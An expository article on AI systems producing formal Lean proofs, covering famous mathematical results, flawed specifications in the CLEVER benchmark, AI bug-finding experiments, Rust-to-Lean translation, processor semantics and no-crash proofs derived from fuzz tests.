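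The supporting proofs are much less useful to other mathematicians. The agents proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. Claude's own assessment of the proof, published by Anthropic, reports that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat another word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. Mathematicians can rely on the result, but the code is not suitable for Mathlib as it stands.

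### The Stacks Project

The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page. This ratio is a better guide than the Fermat ratio to how much Lean is needed to spell everything out, because the Stacks Project proves much more of what it uses.

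Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom gave its agents a loose hierarchy in which they found their own tasks and worked in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught them what good formalisation looks like. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, said the team had been unsure whether so large a body of definitions and theorems would stay consistent.

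Because a reference work has no single final theorem and people will cite any of its thousands of results, the definitions behind every result have to be right. If the agents had translated one definition slightly wrongly, Lean could still accept every proof about it, but the theorems would be true of the wrong object. Mehta mentions only Lean's own check, not an outside recheck like those of the Fermat proof. An outside recheck would have to include people reading the definitions. Of these cases, the Stacks Project is the closest to engineering, where many later proofs would likewise rely on a formal description of a pump or a processor.

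### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known "trivial" zeros. The positions of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no conventional paper, so only the Lean files contain the complete argument. Mathematicians confirmed that the proof is correct before they understood it.

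The statement that they had to compare with Riemann's conjecture was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit this proof. It is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
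```

The statement applies to every complex number `s` at which the zeta function is zero. The next condition excludes the trivial zeros, which are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the true zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. A careless translator could easily overlook details like this. Unlike the Fermat statement, this one also depends on the substantial definition of `riemannZeta`, which experts have to trust or check.

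The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after Alpöge's announcement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any malicious code in the original files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises a log of further checks published by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that a replay of the entire export through Lean's standard kernel was still running on 22 November.

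Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of a formal statement, because a mistranslated one will often fail to imply something it should. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

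### Which Navier–Stokes problem did the proof solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Clay offers another $1 million for settling, roughly, whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents showed that such a flow can break down. The agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and the model GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to formalise and check it in Lean.

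Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, turned this loose question into four precise statements. A proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of three-dimensional space | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | a space that repeats periodically | none | the same |
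| C | all of three-dimensional space | smooth force allowed | for some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
| D | a space that repeats periodically | smooth force allowed | the same |

OpenAI proved C and D. According to the notes to its Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the first theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for ever.

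Anyone can download the files and check the proof, but somebody has to compare the Lean statement with Fefferman's text. In C, for instance, the force must fade quickly at large distances and late times. A formal version without that condition would be a different and possibly much easier theorem, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches a reference statement, but a person has to judge whether the reference statement is right. A reader commenting on Lance Fortnow's post about the result, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), argues that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean, and presumes that people have checked this one carefully.

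Even with a perfect translation of C, people could still disagree about whether C is the question they wanted answered. Statements A and C could both be true. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and would never move without the outside force. The example does not settle whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which is the subject of A and B. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the published result as narrower than the original announcement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof resolves one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

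Both descriptions are fair. Clay's text allows a force, so a proof of C meets its terms, but the theorem does not answer the question for anyone who took the problem to be about unforced fluids. Further checking in Lean could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the informal question meant. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

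### What engineers would have to supply

Mathematicians agree on what a prime number or an elliptic curve is, and Mathlib already contains many of the definitions they use. Engineers have no standard formal definitions for most of what their arguments are about, such as a blocked tube or a tired nurse, and two engineers who use the word "safe" may mean different things. Even after an expert had carefully stated the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, people argued about which version mattered, and few requirements for an infusion pump are nearly as precise.

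Engineers' written arguments also leave out more than mathematicians' do, and physicists' arguments lie somewhere in between. While formalising a widely cited 2006 paper on the Higgs field in Lean, Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath found that a condition the paper gave as sufficient for stability was not sufficient. In Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*, Tooby-Smith explains that physicists tend to spell out less detail than mathematicians do. Buzzard sees no reason why theoretical physics could not follow mathematics, but thinks it would ideally need a million lines of formal physics to build on.

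A missing library is a smaller obstacle than it was before August 2026. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem took only days to build large parts of number theory and geometry that Mathlib lacked. They could do this by reasoning alone, because each missing step followed from the definitions or from published results. Many gaps in an engineer's argument can only be filled by measurement. For example, somebody has to measure whether one turn of the pump's motor delivers one dose when the line is partly blocked, and the result enters the proof as an assumption. People have to check these assumptions because they are part of the final theorem, unlike the Fermat proof's definition of a modular form, which nobody has to check.

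An engineer's argument can be organised in the same way, as a graph of separate claims in which each proof relies only on the statements below it, so that many agents can work on it at once. Reviewers can look for counterexamples to a claim before anyone tries to prove it. They can also test a specification as Sutherland tested the Riemann statement, by checking that expected consequences follow from it. De Moura points out in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that large formalisations need build systems, dependency graphs and code review. Software engineers already use these every day. After a change to a definition, a rebuild shows which proofs no longer work. That matters more for a pump, whose design keeps changing, than for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement will stay the same. The effort of repairing proofs also matters more for the pump. In the Fermat proof, a single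 upgrade of Lean and Mathlib required individual repairs to more than 5,600 files.

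## Stating what the system must do

Every proof about the infusion pump depends on a formal statement of what the pump must do. The doctor who orders a limit of 100 doses a day and the designer who builds the pump both know roughly what the limit means, but the specification has to define it exactly.

### How a specification goes wrong

Each of these five attempts to write down the dose limit sounds reasonable, and each fails for a different reason.

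| Fault | Attempted specification | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | Whenever the count is above 100, the motor is off. | The count stops at 100, so this is true whatever the motor does. |
| Too weak | The pump never gives more than 100 doses a day. | A pump that never gives any dose passes. |
| Too strong | The motor never turns more than 100 times a day. | Nurses also run the motor to fill new tubing, so a good pump fails. |
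| Contradictory | The pump gives a dose at every press of the button, and never more than 100 a day. | No pump can do both if the patient presses 101 times. |
| About the wrong thing | The pump never gives more than 100 doses between one midnight and the next. | It may give 100 doses just before midnight and 100 just after. |

Trying to prove these statements exposes only some of the faults. Nobody can prove that a pump meets the contradictory one, and a good pump fails the one that is too strong, so a failed proof gives someone a reason to check the specification. Vacuous and weak specifications make proofs easier, so a very high rate of successful proofs can be a sign of bad specifications.

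Sorting is the standard small example. A natural first specification is that the output must be in order:

```lean
def OutputOrdered (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input, (sort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem empty_list_passes : OutputOrdered (fun _ => []) := by
  intro input
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

The definition requires only that no number in the output is greater than a later one. The theorem shows that a program which ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. *The Specification Spectrum*, an article on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, contains the same mistake. It recommends testing general properties of AI-written code, but its sample test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order.

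The usual fix is to add `∧ (sort input).Perm input`, which requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items the same number of times. This determines the output for a list of numbers, since only one arrangement is in order, but not always for a list of records. If a hospital sorts its waiting list by urgency, two patients may be equally urgent, and the specification allows either to come first. A stable sort keeps tied records in their original order, so the patient who arrived first stays ahead. If the hospital relies on that, the specification needs another clause to require it.

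None of these clauses limits the running time. A program could try every ordering until it found a sorted one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 billion billion orderings, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. The specification cannot exclude this program, because in Lean two functions that return the same output for every input are equal, even if one is slower. To state a time limit, somebody has to model the program in more detail, for example as a function that also returns the number of comparisons it made.

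### The CLEVER audit

People get specifications wrong even for very small programs. CLEVER, published in 2025, tests AI systems on 161 short programming problems. For each problem, the system must write a Lean specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. The best systems in the original tests completed every step for one problem.

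In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove the two specifications equivalent had to explain whether the reference was wrong, its own version was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the English. In the first run, Claude proved 59 pairs equivalent. It attributed the failure to the reference alone in 66 cases, to its own specification alone in nine, and to two reasonable readings of the English in 22.

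Across all its runs, the audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The researchers sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted them all. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 problems.

Many of the errors would be hard to spot by reading. One specification for an encryption routine shifted the letters in the wrong direction, so it described decryption. Another was supposed to define the median, but for lists of even length it defined the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers. A third allowed a program that always returned −1. Two more required a list of length n even when n was negative, so no program could meet them.

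In 48 of the 80, the author had tripped over some feature of Lean. The most common slip, in 15 problems, was to confuse "and" with "if … then". These two lines show it in simplified form:

```lean
0 < p ∧ result = n % p   -- when p is 0, no result is acceptable
0 < p → result = n % p   -- when p is 0, any result is acceptable
```

The first line was meant to apply the requirement only when p is positive. Instead, it requires p to be positive, which the program cannot control. The opposite mistake is worse. In one problem, the requirement applied only if the output consisted of binary digits, so a program could pass by returning any other text. Another 12 references were missing brackets, which changed how Lean grouped the symbols.

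Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 of the faulty problems, Claude wrote programs while able to see the specifications and proved that the programs met them. Those proofs are valid, but they do not show that the programs do what the English descriptions asked for.

The agents wrote better specifications than a reader might infer from these figures. Claude judged its own specifications reasonable for 159 of the 161 problems, and the researchers inspected its judgements. For 151 of the 157 problems that were possible, it also wrote a program and proved that the program met a reasonable specification Claude had written. Of the four impossible problems, two would have required solving open problems in number theory. Claude's mistakes were mostly missing requirements, and a page of general advice reduced them from ten in the first run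 to two in the next.

Training on published copies of CLEVER is unlikely to explain the findings, because a model that had memorised the references would tend to repeat their errors. GPT-5.1's training data ends before CLEVER's release, and in a sample of 16 references it flagged seven of the nine faulty ones and none of the sound ones.

For another 13 problems, neither specification was wrong, but they disagreed. In two of these, Claude's specifications required the output to keep the order of the input and the reference specifications did not. In another, the program had to return a root of a polynomial as a fraction. Claude's specifications required an exact root, which is impossible for x³ + 2, whose only real root is not a fraction. The reference allowed a small error, although the English description did not mention one.

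### Drafting specifications and testing the drafts

An AI system can draft a specification from documentation, tests or the code itself. Documentation is closest to what people wanted, but it is often ambiguous. Tests are precise about a few inputs but don't cover the rest. Code is complete, but a specification drawn from it may turn the program's bugs into requirements.

That last danger disappears when the requirement really is to do what the existing code does. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project that translates Rocq programs into Lean, using a tool that generates, from the Rocq source, a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Nobody has to write this specification by hand, and the tool can generate it however large the program grows. The translation will also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

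When the code may be wrong, a draft is more like a guess to investigate. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python modules and their documentation, infers properties the functions should have, and runs each function on many generated inputs to look for violations. A violation means either the code or the inferred property is wrong, but the test does not show which. Anthropic therefore had three human experts review each high-priority report and discarded it if any of them was unsure. The review took an hour per bug on average. Mistral's experiment with Leanstral had the same difficulty in telling whether the code or the property was wrong.

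Formalising code can expose bugs even if nobody finishes the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to formalise a software library and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so they may have a commercial interest in this distinction, but the CLEVER results support it.

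Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that AI-written specifications mostly state obvious properties and miss the subtle ones, which fail only when several processes interact or when a mistake has its effect many steps later. Claude's good results on CLEVER do not contradict this, because each CLEVER problem concerns a single function with an input and an output. Wayne's criticism is more relevant than those results to a pump, which has timers, alarms and a button that someone may press at any moment. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the errors in the specifications came from the models' weak knowledge of VeriFast, a tool for verifying programs that use pointers.

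Several tests can find faults in a draft before anyone relies on it. The simplest is to ask whether any program could meet it. A program that provably does is enough to show that the draft isn't contradictory. If none exists, an agent can often prove that too. This theorem covers the CLEVER specifications that required a list of negative length:

```lean
theorem no_program_works :
    ¬ ∃ f : Int → List Int, ∀ n, ((f n).length : Int) = n := by
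  intro ⟨f, h⟩
  have := h (-1)
  omega
```

The proof assumes that such a program `f` exists and uses it to obtain a list of length −1. `omega` then closes the goal, because no list has a negative length.

Testers can check whether a draft specification is too weak by writing deliberately broken programs and checking that each one fails to meet it. For sorting, the result depends on how many clauses the specification has.

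| Program | Ordered | Ordered, a permutation | Ordered, a permutation, stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| Sorts but drops repeated items | passes | fails | fails |
| Sorts but reverses tied records | passes | passes | fails |
| Tries every ordering until one is sorted and stable | passes | passes | passes |

The error in the second row also occurred in CLEVER, where one reference specification accepted a program that removed duplicates. The last row shows that the method depends on imagination, since someone who forgot about running time wouldn't think to write that program. The opposite test uses outputs known to be good. If the specification rejects one, it is too strong or describes something else.

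A second model, given only the formal statement, can also translate it back into English. People who can't read Lean can then help review it. Anyone who knows that users supply the divisor would find "The divisor is positive, and the result is the remainder" odd, and a doctor could object to "between one midnight and the next". But the model may silently correct a mistake as it translates, because it writes what the author probably meant.

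Comparing two independent drafts of a specification, as CLEVER does, is stricter because Lean checks the comparison, but it has two weaknesses. First, the drafts can share a mistake. Three specifications in the audit passed because they reproduced an error in the reference. Second, CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets either one also meets the other. When no program can meet either, this holds automatically, however different the specifications are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring a program that meets each one.

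### Finding the rule that a program breaks

In December 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how much it helps an AI system to know the rule a program should obey. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. A logic bug breaks a rule about what the program is meant to do, often one that nobody wrote down. Nine of the bugs were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression program zstd and one in Brotli, another compressor.

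The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before each fix. In blind trials it had to work out the violated invariant itself, and in informed trials the researchers supplied the invariant. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if, in any of three runs, some input made the old and repaired versions behave differently.

The researchers compared four methods. In code review, an agent reads the code looking for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, the model argues in prose that the code is correct, and a gap in the argument may reveal a bug. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs. Symbolic execution follows the program with symbols in place of the inputs and calculates which inputs would make it reach a given point.

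| Method | Bugs found, invariant withheld | Bugs found, invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution guided by the model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

When the model was given the invariant, trying to prove it in prose exposed every bug. This suggests that if engineers can state their requirements, AI can find where a program breaks them, even without a proof assistant. It is less clear why informal proofs missed 13 bugs in the blind trials. The model may have failed to infer the invariant, or it may have inferred it along with hundreds of others and focused on those. Supplying the invariant also showed the model which part of a large program to examine.

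Two other results suggest that the model could often infer what programmers wanted. The runs turned up 316 further bugs in the old versions, of which 189 were already fixed or known to the maintainers and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. An AI judge verified these findings, so some may be mistaken. The researchers also used the methods on current software. Through code review, they found a flaw that could let a security chip run unverified firmware and another that gave a local macOS user full control of the machine. Using informal proofs, they found several dozen problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel.

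Newer models did better in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from remembering the bugs. When the researchers asked about them without showing any code, recent models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 later ones. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, and ten of the other 12. So the improvement is real, but probably smaller than the difference in total bugs found.

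These programs also give unusually good evidence of what they were meant to do. A PNG file has a published format, and a compressor should return the data it started with. The pump's code, however, might contain the number 100 without any sign of whether the doctor meant a calendar day or any period of 24 hours, and even a skilled reader could not recover that from the code. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as naming "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a remaining challenge.

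### The step that no proof covers

Computer scientists were arguing about the gap between intentions and specifications long before AI could write proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use the result elsewhere. A 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program could never earn that trust, because nobody would read it.

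Proof assistants have largely answered this argument, because people no longer need to read a proof to trust it. The paper's "fundamental logical objection" has lasted better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so there must be a transition between the two, and that transition must itself be informal. Writing a formal requirement only moves the transition, because somebody then has to judge whether the requirement matches what people want. De Millo and colleagues did not reject verification on these grounds, but they wondered how an informal step could fit into its supporters' formalist view.

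They also raised two practical difficulties. First, real specifications are long and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill. Second, a proof that a program matches its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. But in practice, engineers who find a mismatch change whichever seems easier, using what they know of the other.

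The journal printed replies that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, accepted that the transition is informal but denied that this was an objection. Software can be correct in two ways, by matching its specification and by having a specification that matches what users want, and only the first can be proved. Maurer expected verified programs to fail by following their specifications too literally, for example by posting a cheque for $0.00 because no rule forbade it. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, thought such failures mattered more than ordinary bugs because fixing them often meant rewriting the system. Hill cited a survey of 69 organisations in which 40% of maintenance time went on changes users had asked for and 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging.

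Joshua Turner went further than the original paper, arguing that a formal specification is just another program, about as long as the program it describes and as likely to contain mistakes, so a verifier can only show that two programs agree. De Millo and colleagues added in their response that if specifications were less error-prone than programs, nobody would need to write the programs. This is a fair description of the railway payroll, where all the difficulty is in the rules, but it is wrong about sorting. Two clauses describe the result of every sorting program, however intricate, and they can be short because they leave out how to do the sorting.

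Leslie Lamport's reply compared an unverified program to a conjecture and urged the journal to require some argument for the correctness of every program it published. In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that the letter's real purpose had been to change the journal's policy. Lamport also complained that the 1979 paper set sensible engineering against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. The paper was still causing arguments forty years later. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a book of classic papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

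AI makes it more important to write the specification independently of the code. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes the new interest in verification partly to programmers no longer fully understanding the code their agents write. If the same agent also writes the specification, it can misread the request, build the misreading into both the code and the specification, and prove that they agree. Using a different model for the specification helps, as does withholding the code from it, but the shared errors in the CLEVER audit show that separate authors can make the same mistake.

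The best remedy is to involve the person whose intention it was. Sosso and colleagues recommend that a model look for several reasonable readings of a description and resolve the differences before anyone formalises it. For the pump, a model could describe the 200 doses around midnight to the doctor, who could say at once whether that is allowed, despite never having thought to rule it out.

However, a model's questions can only cover the readings it generates. In the CLEVER audit, Claude tried to list every reasonable reading, up to four, of each problem it had not yet matched. The reference was sound for 24 of those problems, but Claude's list included the reference's reading for only nine of them. Discussing the companies now building AI to verify software, Metz similarly writes in *Cyber Defence* that an application's designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people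 use it.

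## Modelling the code, the machine and the surroundings

Before anyone can prove something about running software, a person or a tool has to produce a formal model of the program, the processor and the operating system. If the model is wrong, a valid proof may be useless to the people who run the software.

Binary search shows how this happens. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in the 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*. Twenty years later Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, announced that it had contained a bug for about nine years. The bug was in the line that computes the middle position, `(low + high) / 2`. A natural Lean model of that line, with a proof that the result lies between the two ends, looks like this:

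```lean
def midpoint (low high : Int) : Int := (low + high) / 2

theorem midpoint_between (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ midpoint low high ∧ midpoint low high ≤ high := by
  unfold midpoint
  constructor <;> omega
```

The theorem is true of Lean's `Int`, which has no largest value. Java's `int` stops at 2,147,483,647 and then wraps round to negative numbers. When both positions are 1.5 billion, the Lean function returns 1.5 billion and the Java line returns −647,483,648, which is not a position in any list.

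### Translating the source code

A tool that translates source code into Lean by fixed rules avoids this kind of slip. For the programming language Rust, Charon converts a program into a simpler intermediate form, and Aeneas turns that form into Lean functions. If somebody wrote the same line in Rust for 32-bit numbers, Aeneas would produce roughly this:

```lean
def midpoint (low high : U32) : Result U32 := do
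  let sum ← low + high
  sum / 2#u32
```

`U32` contains only the whole numbers that fit in 32 bits. `Result` allows the function to return a value, stop with an error, or run for ever. In this model the addition fails when the sum does not fit. Anyone who tries to prove that `midpoint` always returns a value therefore gets stuck at the addition, even if they had not thought of overflow in advance. They then have to change the code or add an assumption about the size of the list.

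Aeneas also removes most of the need to reason about memory. In C, a proof about a function that changes a counter must first show that no other pointer refers to the same counter. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary programs in which one part could change a value while another part is using it. Aeneas relies on that check to translate such a function into one that takes the counter's old value and returns the new one.

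Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied such tools to eight pieces of cryptographic code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two projects that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The team took some specifications from existing Lean libraries and wrote others by hand. People wrote the proofs with help from two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

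The paper's main example is a function that decides how much one round of a protocol should shrink a problem. Aleph proved two theorems that each put an upper limit on the function's answer. It broke both proofs into small reusable lemmas and found that one assumption in the first theorem was unnecessary. The theorems are weak specifications because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both. The second also covers only calls in which no further input is waiting.

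The AI provers coped well with branches, simple arithmetic and the routine wrapping that translation adds to code. People still had to find loop invariants, choose lemmas for algebraic identities and decide what to assume about code outside the translated part. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that these findings rest on two theorems and some informal experiments. They expected the division of labour to shift, and it did so quickly. By October 2026, Claude was writing proofs about whole decompression programs, which need many loop invariants.

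The translator becomes part of the trusted base, and translators have bugs too. The same paper cites an independent analysis which found that Hax, an alternative to Aeneas, changes the meaning of some Rust patterns when translating them. When a tool could not handle a function, the team either repaired the tool or rewrote the function in a form the tool accepts. If the product keeps using the original function, the rewritten one is again a hand-made model of it.

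Neither tool chain covered unsafe Rust, the blocks in which programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks. According to a talk by Lean's developers, unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. A Google team is building Anneal, a tool for unsafe code. Programmers write Lean specifications in comments beside the code. Operations that can't be translated enter the proof as axioms, so the proof relies on people having written those axioms correctly.

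Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. The engineers do not restrict themselves to a subset of Rust that suits the proofs, and they keep adding versions optimised for particular processors, so the proofs have to keep up with the code. Son Ho, Aeneas's main developer, who works on the project at Microsoft, says the team is "verifying code faster than we can write it". Cryptography is a favourable case because published standards define what most of the functions must compute, and the functions depend on little except their inputs. However, processor-specific operations have no Rust source to translate, so somebody has to define them in Lean.

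Programmers can also start with the model, writing the program in a proof assistant and extracting ordinary code from it. SampCert, which adds calibrated random noise to data to protect people's privacy, began as a Lean program with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon uses the extracted code in a commercial service. People still have to trust the tool that extracts the code.

### Modelling the processor

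A proof about source code depends on the compiler, unless somebody has proved the compiler correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. Proofs about the machine code avoid that dependence. They require a formal semantics, which defines what each instruction does to the state of the machine. For RISC-V, an open processor design with a small instruction set, a semantics might begin like this:

```lean
structure Machine where
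  pc  : BitVec 64
  reg : Fin 32 → BitVec 64
  mem : BitVec 64 → BitVec 8

def addi (rd rs : Fin 32) (imm : BitVec 64) (m : Machine) : Machine :=
  { m with
    pc  := m.pc + 4
    reg := fun r => if r = rd then m.reg rs + imm else m.reg r }
```

The state consists of the address of the next instruction, 32 registers of 64 bits each, and a byte of memory at every address. The instruction `addi` adds a constant to the contents of register `rs`, puts the sum in register `rd` and advances the instruction address by four bytes. A fuller semantics defines the other instructions in the same way and adds a rule that reads the bytes at the current address and picks the matching definition. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a run of the program, and a theorem about the program covers all its possible runs.

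This definition is wrong because it lets `addi` change register 0, which always contains 0 on a real RISC-V processor, even if a program tries to write to it. Lean still accepts the definition because it describes a possible processor. RISC-V International therefore publishes an official semantics in a language called Sail, which many projects can examine and test against real chips.

Engineers can also prove that a processor's design follows the semantics. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes such a proof for a small RISC-V processor that Microsoft created with extra memory protection. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge showed that for any stream of instructions, the design performs the same memory operations as the Sail specification. They used a commercial hardware-verification tool, which proved simple properties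 first and then used them to prove harder ones. Anyone proving something about software on this processor no longer has to assume that the design follows the specification, but still has to assume that the factory made the chip according to the design.

Proofs about machine code are longer because even a short function becomes a long list of instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that the extra length does little to reduce trust because a computer checks the proof, whereas people have to examine the model, which is smaller for machine code than for a full programming language. One model also covers programs from many compilers and languages. An engineer at zkSecurity avoids the compiler by having Claude Code write RISC-V instructions directly and prove them correct in Lean, an idea that comes from the 2013 paper *Coq: The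 world's best macro assembler?*

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, that applied this approach to 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and Rocq's kernel checked them.

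The specifications came from fuzz tests that the libraries already had. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs such tests continually on widely used open-source software. For an image library, a simplified fuzz test might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image *picture = decode_image(data, size);
    free_image(picture);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem kept this function, which a fuzzer calls once for each input, but replaced the fuzzer's sample of inputs with "every input". For each of 239 such entry points, the property was as follows, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026):

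```text
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
    every run of the compiled test program in the model
        exits normally,
        with no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion
```

The number of inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof, yet the whole project took a few weeks.

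Reusing the tests avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications, because nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash on a bad file. It also limited what the theorems cover. A decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass the test above. If a test for a compressor also decompresses the output and asserts that it equals the original data, the theorem covers that equality too. The theorems don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls.

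The model describes a program with a single thread, so nothing else changes its memory while it runs. The program is also static, so its file contains all the library code it needs, and it runs with a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes Linux, because programs call it to read files and allocate memory. The writer of such a model has to decide, for instance, whether a request to read 1,000 bytes may return only 600, as it may on a real system. If the model always returned all 1,000, a program that mishandled a shorter read could still pass.

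Most people run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the result may not carry over even when the source code is the same. In C, the type `char` holds one byte, but compilers for RISC-V normally treat it as a number from 0 to 255, and compilers for x86, the usual processor family in PCs, treat it as a number from −128 to 127. The following lines behave differently on the two:

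```c
char c = input[0];    /* suppose this byte is 200 */
return table[c];      /* RISC-V: table[200]   x86: table[-56] */
```

If the table has 256 entries, the RISC-V program is safe, but the x86 program reads memory before the start of the table. A proof about the RISC-V file would not reveal that error.

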